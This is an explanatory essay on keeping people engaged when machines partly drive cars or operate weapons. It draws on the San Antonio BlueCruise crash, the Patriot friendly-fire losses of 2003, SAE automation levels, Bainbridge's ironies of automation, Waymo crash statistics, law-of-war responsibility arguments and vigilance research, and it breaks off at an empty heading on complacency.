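# Keeping people engaged in activities that machines partly perform: design and regulation of vehicles and weapons

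## The problem of leaving people in charge of what machines mostly do

In partial automation, a machine performs much of an activity and a person must still perform, supervise or take over the rest. Pilots, plant operators and air-defence crews have worked this way for decades, and many drivers now do. A known weakness is that people who have little to do most of the time tend to lose the attention, understanding and skill that their part requires.

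On the night of 24 February 2024, a driver was heading east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, in a Ford Mustang Mach-E whose BlueCruise system was controlling steering and speed in hands-free mode. The car ahead quickly changed lanes and missed a Honda that had stopped in the lane, but the Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), found no record that the driver or the car had braked or steered before the impact. The investigators concluded that the infotainment system had distracted the driver, who had come to depend too much on the automation. They also judged that the car's collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark. The driver was therefore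 left with the hard part of the task, which was to keep watching, notice both the hazard and the car's failure to respond, and brake or steer in time while travelling about 33 metres every second.

The operator of a Patriot battery has a similar job. Patriot is a US Army system of radar, computers and launchers for shooting down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of the system, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after the operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the computer classifies an object on the radar and fires at it unless the operator intervenes. The operator must be able to tell when the computer has misclassified an object, often from information outside the system, and then stop the launch or abort the missile in flight. There is little time to do this. According to the Arms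 Control Association, crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and attack Iraq's short-range missiles in 2003.

In that war Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed to the system's largely automatic operation and to crews whom the Army had trained to trust the software, in a sky where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Hawley reports that after the loss of the Tornado, and before the F-18 was shot down, units had put their launchers on standby to get a second look before firing. When a false missile track appeared, the battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the order amounted to an order to fire. The director either had not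 known about the mode or had forgotten it. A general later asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### Autonomy belongs to a task

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, advised diplomats to ask about particular tasks rather than whether a car or a weapon "is autonomous". CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) distinguishes three things the word can refer to: which task the machine performs, how complex or intelligent the machine is, and how it relates to the person while it performs the task. A toaster and a mine are both very simple automatic devices, and the important difference between them is the task. A self-driving car may choose its lane and even its route while a person chooses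 the destination. A machine's intelligence does not determine who is in control, since a very capable machine may have to wait for permission and a crude one may select and attack targets on its own.

Three standard terms describe a person's role in relation to a machine. A human is in the loop when the machine stops and waits for approval, as Patriot does in semi-automatic mode. A human is on the loop when the machine acts without waiting but a person can intervene, as in Patriot's automatic mode. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive systems of this kind. A human is out of the loop when the machine acts and nobody can intervene. For example, after a crew launches a "fire and forget" missile, it steers itself to the target and nobody can control it. Armed forces have used such missiles for more than 70 years, but in nearly every case a person has still picked the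 target. In an autonomous weapon system, the machine would also choose the target after a person had activated it.

Leaving the homing to the missile is delegation, which means handing a function to a machine so that no person performs it or has to watch it while it runs. Patriot's automatic mode is only partial automation, because somebody has to watch it, and its safety depends on what that person can do.

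Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people without specifying what the human can see, when that human can step in, or whether stepping in changes anything. They want to drop the metaphor for most AI decision systems. That seems too strong for a weapon with a real control for firing or holding fire, because whether the operator is in, on or out of the loop determines what happens if the operator does nothing. But their complaint is sound, and Hawley makes a similar one about the Patriot missile system. Patriot operated under a requirement of "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined, and officials considered it met with little more than someone sitting at the console. In Hawley's view, a badly trained crew leaves such a system fully automatic in practice, whatever the official arrangement.

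What the warm body may lack is engagement: the attention, understanding and readiness to act that a person needs in order to do the human part of an activity. (Soldiers also speak of engaging a target, which means attacking it and has nothing to do with attention.)

### Who watches the road

Engineers rate automation in cars on a scale from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a car that drives itself everywhere. SAE International, a professional body for engineers, defines the scale in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in who must watch the road and who must act when the system fails. Designers can use SAE International's flow chart to check whether a feature needs the driver's supervision in normal operation and whether it relies on the driver as the fallback.

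| Level | Who must watch the road? | Who must act when the system fails? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised driving (Level 2) | The driver, all the time | The driver, with or without a warning | Ford BlueCruise |
| Conditional automation (Level 3) | The car, under set conditions | The person, when the car asks | Mercedes Drive Pilot |
| Driverless operation (Level 4) | The car, within its operating limits | The car | Local driverless taxi |

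A Level 4 car is a case of delegation within its operating limits, which are the places, times, speeds and weather for which the system is approved. Levels 2 and 3 are partial automation, and the person's duties differ between them. According to a public chart from SAE International (2021), at Level 2 you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". The car need not warn of a problem, as Koopman stresses in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, so the driver has to notice it. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "you ride".

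Level 3 sits awkwardly between the two, because nobody in the car has to watch but somebody has to be available. Few such cars have reached the road. Mercedes brought Drive Pilot to the United States in 2023, for speeds up to about 40 mph on certain roads. Perez reports in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* that the company is now backing away from Level 3 in favour of a more capable Level 2 system and eventually Level 4. General Motors, by contrast, plans to launch "eyes-off" driving in 2028, according to the Associated Press' *From 'Hands-Free' to 'Eyes-Off'* (2026).

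SAE International's levels of driving automation describe how the driver and the car divide the work of driving. A level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can operate at different levels at different times. A driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver while neglecting it. The level therefore specifies who should be watching, but it doesn't show whether anyone is or how much the car can do. In *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, Bierenkoven describes trying the new Mercedes Level 2 system in San Francisco. It changes lanes, turns at intersections and follows a route from one address to another while the driver supervises. Koopman points out that such an advanced car might be practically indistinguishable from a driverless taxi, except that its manufacturer declares a human supervisor responsible for safety.

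Buyers understandably find this confusing. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the SAE scheme in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, and found a gap between the clarity it offers and what its audience understands. They add, however, that it is hard to propose a clearly better scheme.

### The ironies of automation

The classic account of why supervision goes wrong is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote chiefly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that automating such work can enlarge the problems of the human operator that it was meant to remove.

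Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, not chosen because people do them well. They tend to include the difficult parts of the work, since the easy parts were automated first.

Automation also takes away the practice that those difficult parts require. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need a picture of what the plant is currently doing. Manual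 operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to form one, but someone who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have that time. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

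Operators whose work is automated are left to monitor the machine, which people do badly. Laboratory studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. More fundamentally, if the designers installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, no person can check its decisions as it makes them, and the operator can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

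Bainbridge summed this up as the paradox that automation leaves the operator "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is running the process at the time. As a result, the most successful systems, which rarely need help, may require the most spending on operator training.

The paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and it does not measure how large these effects are. For weapons, there is a kind of natural test of whether the argument applies beyond the control room. In a 1992 paper, Hawley applied the research on automation to air-defence command and warned the Army against relying on Patriot's automatic mode. After the shootings of 2003, a member of the investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened. Hawley makes the more modest claim that specialists can predict the kinds of error people will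 make with such systems, but are poor at predicting how many there will be or when.

The point about monitoring is the one that applies most clearly to cars. Koopman imagines a car that stops by itself at stop signs. If it stops at only half of them, its driver stays ready to brake, but hardly any driver will be ready if it stops correctly at 999 in a row and then runs the thousandth. The loss of skill is less certain, since many drivers still drive by hand part of the time. But they have had none of a plant operator's training in supervision, and they may have only seconds to act, while the plant operator sometimes had minutes.

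### The tension

A person may have to keep doing part of an activity because no machine does it well enough or because law or conscience requires it. Automating the rest can then destroy the conditions the person needs to do that part. Hawley describes a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and automation reliable enough to need no help. Returning to manual control is not always possible because, for example, a large salvo of missiles would overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot. Full delegation is possible only where the machine can manage alone and people are willing to let it.

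The two fields differ in their willingness to keep people involved. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) contrasts the military fear that people will lose control over decisions of life and death with the hope, in transport, that removing the driver will bring large benefits. Weapons regulators therefore tend to ask how much human involvement to preserve, while car makers tend to ask how soon they can remove the driver. Meanwhile, both depend on a person to oversee a machine that does most of the work. This role tends to erode the person's abilities, but design can limit the harm. Bainbridge already suggested, for example, letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift.

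Designers, commanders and regulators must first decide what a machine may take over and what must stay with a person, and foresee how automation will make people worse at their part. They must then divide the work and keep people engaged in their share of it, whether that is supervising a car, taking back the wheel or deciding on the use of force. Finally, they must test whether people can do their share, and write rules that require everyone to keep to this division of work.

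## Deciding what may be handed over and what must stay with a person

People who say that an activity cannot be left to a machine may mean that the machine would do it badly, that a person has a duty to do it, or that people would lose something valuable by not doing it. Tests can show whether a machine does a task well, though the answer may change within a few years. The objection based on duty would still apply to a machine that shot more accurately than any soldier, because tests cannot show who has a duty. People have to weigh the value of taking part against what they would gain by stopping. All three claims are easier to assess for a single function, such as changing lanes or choosing a target, than for driving or fighting as a whole.

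### What machines cannot yet do

Schraagen, a Dutch human-factors researcher, argues in *Bounded Autonomy*, a chapter on military AI, that every system has only "bounded autonomy". The term adapts Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people reason with limited information, time and computing power. Engineers use "edge cases" to mean unusual situations that strain a machine's limits, such as a broken traffic light. Schraagen's example is pigeons on the road. A human driver knows what to expect of them, but a self-driving car may detect them correctly without understanding what they are likely to do. It may then brake hard and cause the car behind to run into it.

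Much of driving is coordinating with other people. If a cyclist approaches fast and avoids eye contact, a careful driver waits, even with the right of way. If the cyclist looks up and slows down, the driver may go ahead or wave the cyclist through. In the "Pittsburgh left", a driver turns left across the oncoming lane just as the light turns green, if the oncoming driver is willing to wait. A self-driving car would have to distinguish this custom from bad driving, recognise who the other driver is making room for, and judge whether someone is abusing the custom. Schraagen thought this was far beyond the self-driving cars of the time, and expected frequent stoppages that people would have to sort out.

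Handing tasks to machines is even harder in war than on the road. Schraagen cites Lindsay's argument that AI needs plentiful data and stable collective judgements, and that war destroys both. A self-driving taxi covers much the same streets every day, and few people there try to deceive it, whereas an enemy has good reason to change its appearance, jam sensors and hide among civilians.

Some weapons have selected their own targets for decades. Phalanx and Goalkeeper, designed in the 1970s without AI, are naval guns that shoot down missiles at close range. Operators set minimum and maximum values for features such as speed and angle of approach, then switch the system on. It searches for, tracks and fires at any object within those limits. The designers could automate the task because they had reduced it to a few measurable quantities. As a result, the gun will also destroy a friendly object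 that fits the profile. Whether a machine can take over a task therefore depends on how well people can define the task, as well as on how sophisticated the machine is.

Schraagen supported this scepticism with a list of failed predictions about cars. Elon Musk had promised complete autonomy by 2017, and General Motors had promised mass production of driverless cars in 2019. The industry had spent more than $100 billion since 2010, yet Uber, Lyft, Ford and Volkswagen had all given up their efforts by the end of 2022. Schraagen's scepticism was a fair reading of the record at the time, but driverless taxis have since become the strongest counterexample.

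### The evidence from driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. It runs about 4,000 cars in more than ten US cities and provides over 500,000 paid trips a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo's latest safety figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

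| Outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag deployed | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |

To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal regulators require, regardless of who was at fault. It calculates the human crash rate from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the roughly one third that people don't report to the police, but makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes. For both its own cars and human drivers, it counts crashed vehicles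 rather than crashes, because a single crash can involve two human-driven vehicles.

The difference is greatest at junctions, where human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo had 15. Injury crashes with pedestrians fell from an expected 93 to 7, while front-to-rear crashes fell only by about half, from 169 to 88. An earlier study by the company's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions over 56.7 million miles, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. The newer figures show a similar reduction over nearly five times that distance.

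These are a company's figures about its own product, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, ran one using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 involving several companies' cars, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, which is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

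Both analyses show an advantage for Waymo, but they use very different estimates of how often people crash. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area and did not give extra weight to busy districts or add unreported crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate there is 90% lower than the human rate by its own estimate and about 76% lower by theirs. For all crashes that people would report, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco and no lower in Austin, where the sample was small. The benefit is large by either method, but its size depends on which comparison is used.

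Driverless cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the crashes of all US driverless operators with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when somebody was in the car. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap in severity. They cannot explain why driverless cars had fewer crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that crashes without any injury were also 63% less frequent. Waymo adds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and that crashes that set off airbags fell as much as injury crashes.

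Some critics whom Infobae cites object that the comparison is between new cars with expensive sensors and an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so it mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. That explains at most part of the difference, because emergency braking mostly prevents a car from running into the one ahead, while Waymo's greatest gains are at junctions. An insurance study that Waymo cites compared 25 million of its miles with human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021, and still found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo. But all these comparisons include drunk and tired human drivers. As Teoh and colleagues point out, having fewer crashes than human drivers does not by itself make a car safe. An alert, sober driver would be a harder standard to beat, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

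The evidence also bears on Schraagen's pigeons. If driverless cars often braked for no good reason, other drivers should run into them more often. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into driverless cars 40% less often than into human-driven cars, although with only 13 cases the true difference could be zero. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times for every time they hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one.

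The figures exclude freeways and come from cities without appreciable snow. The cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo does not yet report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a reliable comparison. Its cars had no fatal crashes in the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance, so this is weak evidence that the cars are safer. Other companies do not publish enough mileage for anyone to calculate their crash rates, and Waymo's record is not evidence of their safety. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

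Waymo's cars can also request help from a remote employee in confusing situations. This is still delegation in the sense used here, because the car initiates the request and nobody has to watch it drive. But the service still faces edge cases, which it handles partly by having the car stop and request help. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer cited earlier on Level 2 cars, warns in Infobae that summary statistics can play down traffic jams and minor incidents of this kind.

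In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey concludes that "on a limited scale" these cars are safer than human drivers. That is enough to refute the general claim that no machine can be left to drive among people. Anyone who says that driving cannot be delegated now has to specify which part of it, on which roads, and why. The evidence does not cover cars that drive most of the way while their owners supervise, because Waymo's record is from cars without drivers and doesn't show how well a person would have supervised them.

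### Duties that fall on a person

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to take precautions to spare civilians. Its proportionality rule also prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. If a commander is considering destroying a bridge that refugees also use, the bridge's military value depends on the plan for the coming days and on what else the enemy could cross. There is no formula for weighing that value against the refugees' lives.

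A machine might judge this badly, but there is also a legal reason to leave the judgement to a person. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and they are people. A computer cannot violate the treaty or appear before a court. The commander may use a computer's estimate of the blast radius but still has to judge whether the attack is lawful. Somebody must therefore know enough about what the weapon will do, where and for how long, to make that judgement, though this does not mean that a person must approve every shot.

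The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no life to protect, so it need not shoot first when in doubt, and it doesn't panic or want revenge. *Warfare* (2026), a short overview of autonomous weapons, quotes a Pentagon official who made a similar point in 2005: "They don't get hungry. They're not afraid." It also cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

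Arkin's argument is serious because machines should be compared with soldiers as they actually behave. But it is a prediction about performance, and testing it would require counts of unlawful killings by machines and by soldiers in similar circumstances. Those counts would be far harder to collect than crash reports. Armies can also get some of the benefit without delegation, for example by putting cameras on rifles to keep an honest record of shootings. If Arkin proved right, commanders would have a good reason to use such weapons, but they would still have to judge whether each attack was lawful.

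#### The responsibility gap

Another objection is that when a machine kills wrongly, there may be nobody to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the general argument in 2004, about machines that learn:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour well enough.
2. A machine that goes on learning in use may come to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control.
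3. The machine is not a responsible agent either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of what it does.

Robert Sparrow applied this line of thought to weapons in 2007:

1. Killing in war is permissible only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong target, or if its choices go beyond what they programmed.
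3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander's order did not determine the choice.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
5. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use such a weapon.

The premise about the commander is the weakest. It is fair to blame a commander for choosing to send out a weapon knowing that nobody can predict what it will attack, just as we blame someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park. *Warfare* similarly argues that existing weapons are tools, and that the person who decided to use one is a better candidate for blame than the tool. It concedes that the blame can seem unfair when the machine does something unexpected.

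A smaller gap in responsibility remains. Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, and a commander who relied in good faith on a well-tested weapon may not have had one when it failed. The same is true when an ordinary missile goes astray, and few people conclude that all missiles are wrong. The gap matters most when a weapon regularly behaves in unexpected ways. The argument therefore supports a complete ban less than it supports requiring anyone who deploys a weapon to be able to predict its effects well enough to answer for them.

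Adding an operator does not necessarily meet this condition. If a Patriot operator has seconds to approve a launch and cannot check the computer's classification, the army has somebody to blame, but that person had little control over what happened. By Matthias's principle, blaming the operator would be unfair, and the responsibility lies mainly with those who designed the job and assigned the operator to it.

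#### Dignity

Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and the philosopher Peter Asaro raised an objection that would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Their arguments differ in detail, but share roughly these steps:

1. It is permissible to kill a person deliberately only if somebody has considered the reasons for and against it and understands what it is to take a life.
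2. A machine can match sensor data to a description of a target, but it cannot understand the value of a life.
3. When a machine selects and attacks a person by itself, nobody has considered whether to kill that person.
4. So the machine's users treat the victim as an object to be processed, which violates the victim's dignity even if the victim was a lawful target.

The opening premise seems too broad, because it would also make much artillery fire wrong. Artillery crews fire at map coordinates and rarely consider anyone in particular. Defenders of the argument can reply that somebody at least decided to attack those people at that place and time, or they can accept that much artillery fire is wrong. Soldiers also sometimes kill out of hatred or panic, and it is hard to see how this respects the victim's dignity more than a machine would. And if a machine did spare more civilians, the survivors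 might care more about that than about who or what made the decision.

These objections weaken the argument but do not refute it. The argument seems strongest against a weapon that spends hours searching a wide area for anyone who fits a general description, since nobody may have considered the people it finds. It has little force against a ship's gun that shoots at missiles. This is a reason to treat weapons aimed at people more strictly than weapons aimed at objects, even when they use the same technology.

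### The value of taking part

The remaining objection concerns the effect on the person who stops doing the activity. Acting responsibly in traffic requires control over the car, knowledge of the situation, and awareness of others as people one might hurt. A driver who slows down for a hesitant cyclist exercises all three. When the car drives itself, its user becomes a passenger who need not notice the cyclist and may eventually lose the skill to respond. The cyclist can no longer exchange a glance with a driver. These losses can begin with partial automation, while the user is still supposed to be responsible.

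This argument is based on reflection about what driving is like, without any measurement of how much drivers engage with one another now. At motorway speed, most drivers see other cars more than other people, so they may have less engagement to lose than the argument suggests.

Driving is also a way of making one's own decisions. In *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) distinguish three things that respect for personal autonomy might mean here. The first is letting people decide how to drive, such as when to overtake and how fast to go. They argue that this favours conditional forms of automation over full automation. The second is letting people travel as they need to in order to live the life they want. Important benefits of this kind come only with full automation. A blind person could travel alone in a driverless taxi, but not in a car that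 needs supervision. The third is giving people a say in transport policy, including which kinds of automation their cities get.

Santoni de Sio and Fossa also propose that designers should start from the aspects of human autonomy worth protecting and then ask what kind of automation serves them. On this view, a higher level of automation need not mean less autonomy. Engineers tend to work in the opposite order, starting from a level of automation and regarding autonomy as whatever is left for the person to do.

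The main reply to the engagement argument is that people die on the roads. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents US state safety offices, complains of a double standard in which people expect driverless cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. A pedestrian has not agreed to run a greater risk so that someone else can have a richer experience of driving. Where good evidence shows that a driverless service is safer, the value of taking part in driving does not justify banning the service, although it may justify letting people drive themselves if they do so safely.

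This reply works only where there is such evidence. On most roads a car still needs an attentive driver to avoid crashes, so engagement there matters chiefly for safety. Killing in war is different because the harm is intended. Many people think that whoever decides to kill should feel the weight of the decision, partly because that feeling may make them hesitate. Arkin points out that fear and anger also lead soldiers to kill wrongly. This is a reason to doubt that emotions always restrain soldiers, but it does not show that a decision made without feeling is better.

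### Five questions for each function

A designer, commander or regulator can combine these considerations by asking five questions about one function at a time:

1. Can people specify success well enough to test for it?
2. Does law or morality require a person to make the judgement?
3. Can anyone undo or limit the harm from a mistake?
4. When the machine fails, is the failure obvious in time?
5. Is there a safe fallback that does not depend on a person's quick reaction?

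If a person has a duty to make a judgement, that person must make it, though a machine may supply information or carry out the decision. The answers about success and harm determine how much evidence a designer needs before delegating a function. The answers to the last two questions show whether keeping a person on standby would help. If failures are hard to notice and there is no safe fallback, the person on standby has to notice what the machine has missed and correct it within seconds, which the Ford driver in San Antonio failed to do. It is then better to narrow the operating limits, build a fallback, or leave the function with a person who performs it continuously.

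| Question | Motorway driving | City taxi service | Defence against incoming missiles | Attacks on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people specify success? | Mostly, but stationary cars and debris are hard cases | Largely, on mapped streets | Yes for speed and course; less so for telling friend from enemy | No; surrender and proportionality depend on context |
| Must a person judge? | Not each manoeuvre | Not each manoeuvre | Yes, whether and where to switch the system on | Yes, whether the attack is lawful |
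| Can anyone undo or limit the harm? | Rarely, at high speed | Often, since many collisions are slight | No, whether it fires wrongly or fails to fire | No |
| Is failure obvious in time? | Not reliably | Sometimes; the car can ask for help if it detects a problem | Often not; a misclassified aircraft looks like a missile on the screen | Often not; a wrongly identified person looks like a valid target |
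| Is there a safe fallback? | Only if the car can leave the traffic by itself | Usually, by slowing down and stopping | Often none | Usually, by holding fire |
| Reasonable division | Delegate only if the car can detect its own limits and stop safely; otherwise the driver stays engaged | Delegate within operating limits, with evidence for each operator | Delegate the interception; a person decides when, where and against what to permit it | A person decides on the attack; a machine may search, inform and guide |

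A motorway is a harder case than a city, even though it has no pedestrians and little cross traffic. A taxi confused at 20 mph can usually stop where it is, while a car that stops in a motorway lane creates the hazard that the Ford failed to avoid. City collisions also tend to be less severe. In 41% of the collisions with other vehicles or objects that Waymo reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. But city streets do not always offer a safe fallback. The Cruise car that dragged the pedestrian was trying to pull over after the collision, when it should have stayed still.

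Missile defence has some of the least comfortable answers in the table, yet navies have delegated it for decades. They accept the risk because a missile may arrive before anyone can deliberate, and they could lose the ship if they do nothing. They can reduce the risk by switching the system on only when an attack is likely and by keeping friendly aircraft away. Such systems are more dangerous when many friendly aircraft are nearby, as in 2003, when Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft.

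Decisions to attack people are rarely as urgent as decisions to intercept missiles. Soldiers under fire may have to respond at once, but an attacker who is unsure about a target can usually wait, look again or call off the attack. The speed of machines is therefore a much weaker reason to let them decide to kill a person than to let them intercept a missile.

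## Foreseeing how partial automation weakens the human part

After deciding to leave part of a function to a person, a designer needs to predict how working beside the machine will change that person. Bainbridge reasoned about this from observations of process plants. Psychologists have also measured it since the 1940s, in radar operators, pilots, students at simulators and, more recently, doctors. Their experiments can be used to predict fairly well which part of the human job will suffer under a given arrangement, but not how much it will suffer. Most used simple tasks and short sessions, and researchers who have studied professionals doing realistic work often disagree about whether there is any harm.

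### Falling attention

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a clock with a blank face and a single pointer that jumped one step every second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, it made a double jump, and the watcher had to press a key. Anyone who was paying attention could see the double jump easily. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that men who watched for two hours missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and between 26% and 28% in each later half hour. Men who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not get worse.

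Most of the loss therefore came within the first hour. Psychologists still disagree about its cause. Some think monotony lets the mind drift. Others think continuous watching is hard work that uses up a limited capacity, and point out that people find such tasks stressful and tiring. The disagreement matters to a designer because a bored watcher needs something to do and an exhausted one needs a rest. Mackworth's rotation does not settle it, since a break relieves both. Either way, the watcher responds more slowly and then stops responding, though they may still be facing the display with open eyes.

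Rarity alone seems to make people miss more of what they are looking for. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects, a task similar to screening luggage by X-ray. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything learn to give up the search sooner and to answer "no" more readily.

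Volunteers may have made some of these misses by pressing the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their previous answer, and the effect of rarity disappeared in their version of the task. Wolfe's group then repeated the test with more realistic luggage images and still found many misses after corrections. The effect seems to be real for difficult searches, though the 30% figure comes from one laboratory task.

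Suppose a machine makes ten mistakes in a thousand cases and a person checks every case. A designer who had tested the checker with frequent mistakes, and found that the checker missed 7% of them, would expect 0.7 of the ten to be missed. At the 30% miss rate that Wolfe and colleagues found for rare targets, the checker would miss three. A machine that makes fewer mistakes is still safer overall, because there are fewer to miss, but the person adds much less protection than the test suggested.

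### Losing track of the situation

A person can be wide awake and still not understand what is happening. Situation awareness means knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Mica Endsley, the engineer who developed this definition, treats these as three levels, each depending on the one before. A pilot may read the altitude correctly but fail to realise that it is too low for the terrain, and so fail to foresee a collision.

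*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports an experiment on whether automation reduces people's awareness. Volunteers made navigation decisions for a car journey under five arrangements, which gave increasing control to an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. In the first, the volunteers decided alone. In the next three, the system offered advice, acted once they agreed, or acted unless they objected. In the last, it decided and acted while they watched. The system then failed, and everyone had to decide unaided.

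Volunteers who had been watching a fully automatic system took longer to decide after the failure. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant. Across the five arrangements, the rank correlation between the amount of automation and awareness was −0.84, where −1 would mean that awareness fell with every increase in automation. The correlation with performance after the failure was the same. The volunteers' reported workload did not differ reliably between arrangements, so Endsley and Kiris concluded that the likely cause was the change from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one. This fits Bainbridge's view that people learn what a process is doing by acting on it.

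A supervisor who has lost awareness in this way can often read out the current speed or setting but hesitates when asked what will happen next. In some experiments, however, automation has improved awareness by freeing people to look around. That advantage tends to disappear when they have another task, and most supervisors eventually take one on. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on both drivers' workload and their glances away from the road as mixed.

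### Complacency and automation bias

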